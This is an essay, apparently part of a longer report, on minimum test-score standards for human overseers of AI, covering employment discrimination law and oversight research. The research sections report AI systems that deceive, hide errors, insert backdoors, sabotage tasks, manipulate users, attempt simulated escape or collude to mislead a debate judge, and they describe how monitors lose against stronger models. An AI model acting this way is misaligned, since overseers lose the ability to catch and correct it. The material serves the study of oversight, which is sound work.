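Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against both requirements because they excluded Black workers disproportionately and neither was significantly related to success in the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. Lawyers call this kind of liability "disparate impact".

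Four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the first table, a test with a gap of 0.8 satisfies the rule only at the lowest minimum score. The rule is a rough guide and is unreliable for small groups. If nine of ten men and seven of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.78, but chance could easily produce that difference.

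Failing the four-fifths rule does not make a test illegal. Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a case has gone through three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice, such as a minimum score, causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

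The Guidelines describe three ways to justify a test. Criterion evidence shows that scores predict performance. Content evidence shows that the test is a representative sample of the job. Construct evidence shows that the test measures a characteristic important for the job. All three require extensive documentation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), counts 34 essential items for criterion evidence, 19 for content and 25 for construct.

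An employer could defend a seeded-error test mainly with content evidence, provided the errors resemble those in the actual work. The Guidelines do not accept content evidence alone for a test of intelligence or aptitude, so a cognitive minimum would need one of the other two kinds of evidence. Without a study of overseers to cite, an employer would have to run one or argue from studies of similar jobs. Under the Guidelines, a cut score should also normally match what the employer expects of an acceptable worker, which favours basing it on a tolerable error rate rather than a percentile.

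A minimum score on a cognitive test is especially open to challenge at the third step. A rejected applicant could propose a seeded-error test as the alternative, and the employer would have to explain why it did not use one.

The 1991 Act forbids employers from fixing adverse impact by setting a lower cut score for one group. Discarding the results afterwards is also legally risky. New Haven, Connecticut, did so after white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. An employer therefore needs to look for adverse impact while designing the test.

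Title VII protects employees and job applicants but generally not independent contractors, and many raters are contractors. Courts have also held that it does not cover uniformed military personnel, so the armed services do not have to defend the AFQT in this way.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

An executive order of April 2025 made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to consider race to avoid being sued. The office said disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

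The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would make a minimum score on a cognitive test very easy to defend. It presumes that aptitude tests are job-related, and would hold an employer liable only for a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness". An employer would not need a validation study. The person suing would have to prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost, and would lose if that were reasonably debatable.

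This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The opinion lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, and they are close to the two requirements the Court rejected in 1971. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that Duke Power probably did mean to discriminate. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court decided the case on the premise that the company had no such intent.

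A group of former agency leaders has also rejected the opinion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports their argument that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and overlooks how the majority reconciled the two parts of the statute.

The opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It has already had large effects on federal enforcement. Under its new enforcement plan, the EEOC will neither start nor continue lawsuits based on disparate impact, according to Littler's *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan*. The OPM, which sets personnel rules for the federal government, has removed the Guidelines from its own regulations but still requires federal agencies to use job-related selection methods based on a sound analysis of the job.

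The EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the agency does not appear to have published it by early December. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that rescission would not change Title VII. Rejected applicants could still sue, and state agencies could enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. Employers would lose an officially approved way of defending their tests. The EEOC says it can issue binding Title VII rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the substance of the Guidelines was never binding law. Judges who found the Guidelines' approach persuasive may keep using it.

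A developer that adopts a cognitive minimum now runs little risk of EEOC action on this issue, but it could still face a private lawsuit years later, perhaps under a government with different views. A validation study is the best protection against such a lawsuit, and it would also show whether the test works. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute. Age discrimination is a concern with timed reasoning tests because older people tend to score lower on them.

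### The European test

The EU legal term for the same problem is indirect discrimination. EU equality directives cover sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Under them, an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Intent is irrelevant, and the directives contain no four-fifths rule. Once a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to justify the rule.

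A Greek case shows how this could apply to a minimum score. Greece required everyone entering its police academy to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. Maria-Eleni Kalliri, a rejected candidate, challenged the rule. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that effective policing was a legitimate aim but doubted that the rule was necessary, since the academy could test candidates' physical ability directly.

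A cognitive minimum for overseers could face the same objection. The AI Act requires competent oversight, which gives the employer a legitimate aim, but a national court could ask why the employer did not instead test whether candidates catch errors. Adverse impact by ethnicity is harder to prove in much of Europe because many employers do not record applicants' ethnicity.

### Whose values a minimum would favour

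Even if every group passed at the same rate, a minimum score would be open to another objection, because many overseers judge what is good as well as what is true. A rater may have to choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one, and an official may have to decide how much hardship justifies an emergency payment. A high score on a reasoning test gives nobody special authority on such questions. A minimum would therefore let a narrower group of people shape how AI systems behave, without making their choices more legitimate.

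The philosopher David Estlund describes a related mistake, the "expert/boss fallacy", which is to assume that people who know better therefore have the right to decide. The objection to a minimum score goes further, because on that view able people don't know better about values.

A minimum score can substantially reduce a group's share of the people who qualify. Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants and its average score is 0.8 standard deviations below that of the others. If 90% of the other applicants pass, the group would make up 16% of those who pass. Its share would fall to 10% if half of the others pass, and to 4% if a tenth do. Views on welfare, religion or policing may well differ between those who pass and those who don't.

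However, abolishing the minimum would not make raters representative. OpenAI had roughly 40 raters for InstructGPT, too few to represent the public no matter how it chose them. OpenAI also tested raters for agreement with its own researchers, which selected directly for the researchers' values. An ability test selects for those values only to the extent that they correlate with ability, so a developer concerned about representation should worry about the agreement test first.

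Defenders of a minimum can reply that different people can check facts and choose values. A broad panel, whose members need only understand the questions, would set the rules, and tested overseers would apply them. This works well for insulin doses because the same value question comes up in every case, so the panel can settle it in advance. Patients and the public can help decide how many needless overrides are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous dose, and the doctor then only has to spot the wrong doses.

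It works less well for an official who reviews an AI's decisions on emergency housing payments. Suppose the rules give a payment to anyone in severe hardship through no fault of their own. The AI rejects a cleaner whose income covers the rent, noting that a third of that income leaves the account every month as "discretionary transfers". The official can confirm that the AI read the bank statements correctly. But the money goes to the cleaner's parents abroad, who have no other income.

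The panel could settle whether supporting parents counts as discretionary, which is a question of values, but somebody first has to notice the question. An official who has never sent money home may read an accurate summary and approve the rejection, however high their test score, while one from a family where children support their parents might question it at once. Deciding which facts to look into depends on a sense of what matters, so the two jobs overlap.

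A sympathetic official who misreads the statements might make the opposite mistake and grant the payment to someone who is moving savings between accounts. Good values don't prevent that mistake, so dropping the factual test would not solve the problem.

The panel can find many of the missed questions if it reviews a random sample of ordinary decisions as well as the cases officials refer to it. Suppose the office rejects 5,000 applications a year, and 100 of them depend on a question like the cleaner's that nobody noticed. A sample of 200 rejections would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of these cases. The panel could then write a rule about family support for officials to apply. Panel members would still have to recognise the problem, so the panel should include people who have experienced the kinds of hardship it judges.

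The work is harder to divide this way when raters compare whole answers, because one answer can be more accurate and the other kinder. A developer could ask tested raters which claims are false, then tell a broader group about the errors and ask which answer they prefer. The developer would have to pay for two reviews of each answer, and someone would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for kindness.

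## Whether a human minimum matters when AI outperforms experts

A minimum standard is useful only if people who meet it oversee AI noticeably better than people who don't. If an AI does the task better than any candidate, the differences between candidates may be too small to matter.

Suppose an AI answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. A person who gets 70% right alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, will know the answer to about 7 of the 10 questions the AI gets wrong. A person who gets 60% right will know about 6. Choosing the better person therefore prevents at most about one more error per 1,000 answers. Either person will introduce more errors than they correct unless they defer to the AI on about 98% of the 300 to 400 questions where they are wrong and it is right.

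Errors can still be worth preventing at a rate of one per 1,000, since an insulin system with that rate would give 100 wrong doses in every 100,000. The objection is more serious if the AI's errors are too subtle for any candidate to recognise, or if the AI is hiding them.

### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an AI that tries to get away with something and a usually weaker overseer that tries to stop it. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, and the difference between the ratings predicts who will win:

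**overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))**

A is the AI's rating and O is the overseer's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, and the model describes how that skill depends on general ability. Below a certain level of general ability, the overseer can't really play, and a little more ability makes no difference. For example, a bright toddler loses every game of chess, as other toddlers do. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability until the overseer plays as well as anyone can. More ability then adds nothing, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

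Engels and colleagues found both plateaus in a toy game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. The researchers had AI models write programs to play the game, and roughly measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on AI answers. The weakest models were all about equally bad. Stronger ones did better, but extra ability no longer helped once a model had found the winning strategy.

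The table applies the model to invented ratings. In this example, the lower plateau ends at a general ability of 1,000 and the upper one begins at 1,400.

| Overseer's general ability | Oversight skill | Chance of success against an AI rated 1,200 | Chance of success against an AI rated 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 800 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,100 | 900 | 15% | 2% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 24% | 3% |
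| 1,400 | 1,200 | 50% | 9% |
| 1,600 | 1,200 | 50% | 9% |

The lower plateau ends where an overseer understands the task well enough for more ability to help, which gives "minimum competence" a meaning that a percentile lacks. An organisation that raised its minimum from 900 to 1,000 would turn people away and gain nothing, so a useful minimum has to be above 1,000. Performance rises steadily after that, so the model doesn't determine how far above 1,000 the minimum should be.

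Studies of ordinary jobs found no such bend in the relationship between test scores and performance. But those studies mostly covered people who already held the job, and most of them presumably had at least the minimum ability to do it. Someone who oversees an AI on work beyond their training may not have that ability. However, there is little evidence for a lower plateau in real oversight. Engels and colleagues used straight lines without plateaus to estimate success rates in more realistic games.

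The table partly supports the objection. Moving from the lower plateau to the upper one raises the overseer's chance of success by 41 percentage points against the weaker AI, but by only 8 against the stronger one. Those 8 points can still matter if the AI misbehaves repeatedly and one detection is enough to stop it. Over 20 attempts, if each is independent, the least able overseer has about an 18% chance of catching at least one, and the most able about 85%. The real difference would be smaller, because an overseer who falls for a trick once will probably fall for it again.

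### Debate and the other games

In the study's Debate game, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a third model reads the transcript and picks the winner. When the debaters were 400 points above the judge in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7%. A judge who tossed a coin would get 50%, so this result is not evidence that debate lets a weak judge oversee a strong AI. In the other three games, overseers had to find a hidden saboteur, detect a backdoor in a program or contain an AI in a simulated escape. Their estimated success rates were lower, at 9.4% to 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games.

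More encouragingly, judges' ratings in debate rose with their general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, so a better judge helped however capable the debaters were. In the backdoor game, the overseer's rating barely rose with ability. The benefit of a minimum standard may therefore depend on how an organisation arranges oversight. The debate result also requires the debaters to truly oppose each other, and capable models might instead work together to mislead the judge.

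All the players were AI models, and the deceptive ones were following instructions to deceive. People might do better or worse. Engels and colleagues note, for example, that many of their backdoors would be obvious to a human.

The success rates also assume that a trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. If a person were the first link in this chain, they would only need to be competent to oversee its weakest AI. Their competence would still affect the whole chain, because every link has to succeed. If three links each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time. If the human link succeeds only 60% of the time, that falls to 49%. A human minimum could therefore matter even if the last AI in the chain were far more capable than any person. But the study also found that adding links does not help in games that favour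 the deceiver.

### People with AI assistance

Debate is one way for AI to help a judge who knows less than it does. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two others. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer. In prover-verifier games, a capable model has to produce solutions that a less capable one can check. All three would lower the ability an overseer needs if recognising a flaw is easier than finding it.

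*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 online workers with GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind today's best, on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's 68.9%. The workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for when to overrule the model could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. The best rule the researchers found added 0.4 points, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

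A new group of workers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. They got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% for unaided workers and 37.7% for the model. The help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Workers tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. As in Riedl and Weidmann's study, the gain came mainly from adopting the model's correct answers.

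The model split each problem into smaller questions for another group to answer. This helped with long texts and searches for facts, but it produced no correct answers on the 17 deception cases in the test. In those cases, the questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously, so a person could answer all of them and still miss the deception.

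The deception tasks also show how much the required ability varies. In one set, an AI agent did an ordinary office task and sometimes also carried out hidden sabotage. Unaided workers judged 42% of these cases correctly, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. In the contest model's terms, they may have been on the lower plateau. In another set, an assistant tried to steer a user into something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. The workers got 83% of these right and the model 82%, a difference of one case in 60. The workers were good at noticing manipulation, but the model was better at noticing technical threats.

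Xu and colleagues recruited lay people and did not compare the more able with the less able. An experiment could do so by giving a randomly chosen half of overseers an AI critic, then comparing the test scores of overseers in both groups with the errors they catch. A minimum would matter less if the critic helped weak overseers catch as many errors as strong ones, and more if only strong overseers could tell good criticism from bad.

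### Experts whose own answers were wrong

Hiring experts does not fully solve the oversight problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, with answers that nobody could guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

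Astra did not appear to do so well at first. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the researchers, as saying that Astra initially scored in the late eighties. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the researchers then gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. In several cases, Astra identified a mistake in the expert's solution instead. The experts rechecked their work, found subtle errors deep in their calculations and corrected their answers.

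The rise from the late eighties to 98% means that about five of the 50 answers went from wrong to right. Some of these may not have been experts' mistakes, because the researchers also adjusted the grading for two problems with unclear conventions. But anyone who graded with the original answers would have marked several correct solutions wrong, and training on those grades would have penalised the model for being right. Raising the minimum for graders would hardly have helped, since these were already among the best in their fields.

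The experts could, however, confirm an error once Astra had pointed it out. Andreas Karch, a physicist who supplied one of the wrong answers, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and that it has comments on nearly all of them. This supports the idea behind critique, though the experts were checking criticism of their own calculations. A less able judge might have accepted Astra's argument without understanding it, and would then have been just as convinced by a wrong one.

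*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in six widely used physics tests. Physicists reviewed answers that the tests had marked wrong. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of 250 were errors by a model. The rest were marked wrong because of unclear questions, wrong reference solutions or mistakes by automatic graders. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because its key had the equivalent √6P/18.

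Experts had written some of the faulty material. In one test of 50 questions from specialists in condensed matter physics, the reviewers had to repair 29 and discard another. But the reviewers were also experts, each working in their own subfield, and they could usually determine which answer was right. The audit is less informative about the more dangerous mistake of accepting a wrong answer, because for four of the six tests the reviewers looked only at questions where every attempt by the model had been marked wrong.

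### When time is the limit

Specialists may run out of time to check an AI's work carefully before the work becomes too hard for them to check. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could understand most individual actions of an AI given enough time, but that AI systems take far too many actions for anyone to spend that long on each.

If so, differences between people matter because they affect how much each person can check. Suppose a group of agents takes 1,000 actions a week, five of them harmful, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to understand each action. In 40 hours, the reviewer can check 80 actions chosen at random, with about a 34% chance of finding at least one harmful one. A reviewer who needs only 20 minutes can check 120, with about a 47% chance. The faster reviewer has this advantage even if neither reviewer is more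 capable than the agents.

The essay is more than two years old and is mainly about AI that isn't much smarter than people. It acknowledges that some actions could be too subtle to understand with any feasible amount of time or money. Faster reviewers would not help with those actions.

### Checking the statement instead of the proof

In mathematics, software such as Lean can do most of the overseer's work by checking every step of a proof. A persuasive but wrong argument fails the check, so the AI that writes the proof can be far more capable than the person who relies on it. The person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean's formal language expresses the intended theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem given to Anthropic's agents was a single line.

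Fermat's theorem says that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Leaving out the word "positive" makes the statement false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. People would probably notice this mistake, since the agents could not prove the theorem. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof that does not establish Fermat's theorem.

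Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and in its standard library any number divided by zero is 0. A formula that looks right to a mathematician may therefore mean something else. Somebody also has to check the definitions, written elsewhere, that the statement relies on. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which helps reveal an unproved assumption.

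Small differences in a statement can matter even when everyone agrees that the proof is correct. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The official problem can be solved by proving that the flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Whether it can break down without one is a separate question, though the formal statements differ by only a single term.

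The person who checks a statement needs to read the formal language, know the field's definitions and understand what the question was meant to ask. They also have to think of cases in which the statement does not match its purpose, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had to think of testing a refund. This requires both knowledge and reasoning. Because there is so little to read, an organisation needs few people for the job and can set a high minimum and give them plenty of time.

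A test for this job would be fairly easy to build. An expert could take 40 correct statements and alter half of them by dropping a condition, adding an impossible one or swapping a definition. Candidates would say which statements were faulty and why. The answer key would be more reliable than most because the expert would know what had changed.

Somebody must also decide which statements are worth proving. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) set AI systems 68 open problems to prove or disprove in Lean. The best system solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. Lean could check any proof but not choose the problems, so Bloom, a mathematician, selected them from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty. Similarly, Sous (2026) writes in *Is Physics Dead?* that the hardest part of calculations in physics is mostly deciding which ones matter. A test of that judgement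 would have no agreed answer key, so an employer would have to rely on applicants' past work.

Most overseers do not have a formal statement to check. In open-ended AI research, for example, it is often unclear whether a project has succeeded. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of agents on such work, run in partnership with the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers. Those people knew the problems well, but few organisations will have an overseer who has already done the same work.

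In some jobs, software can check only part of the AI's output. A hospital can program an insulin system never to exceed a maximum dose, but a doctor still has to notice when that maximum is too high for a patient with failing kidneys.
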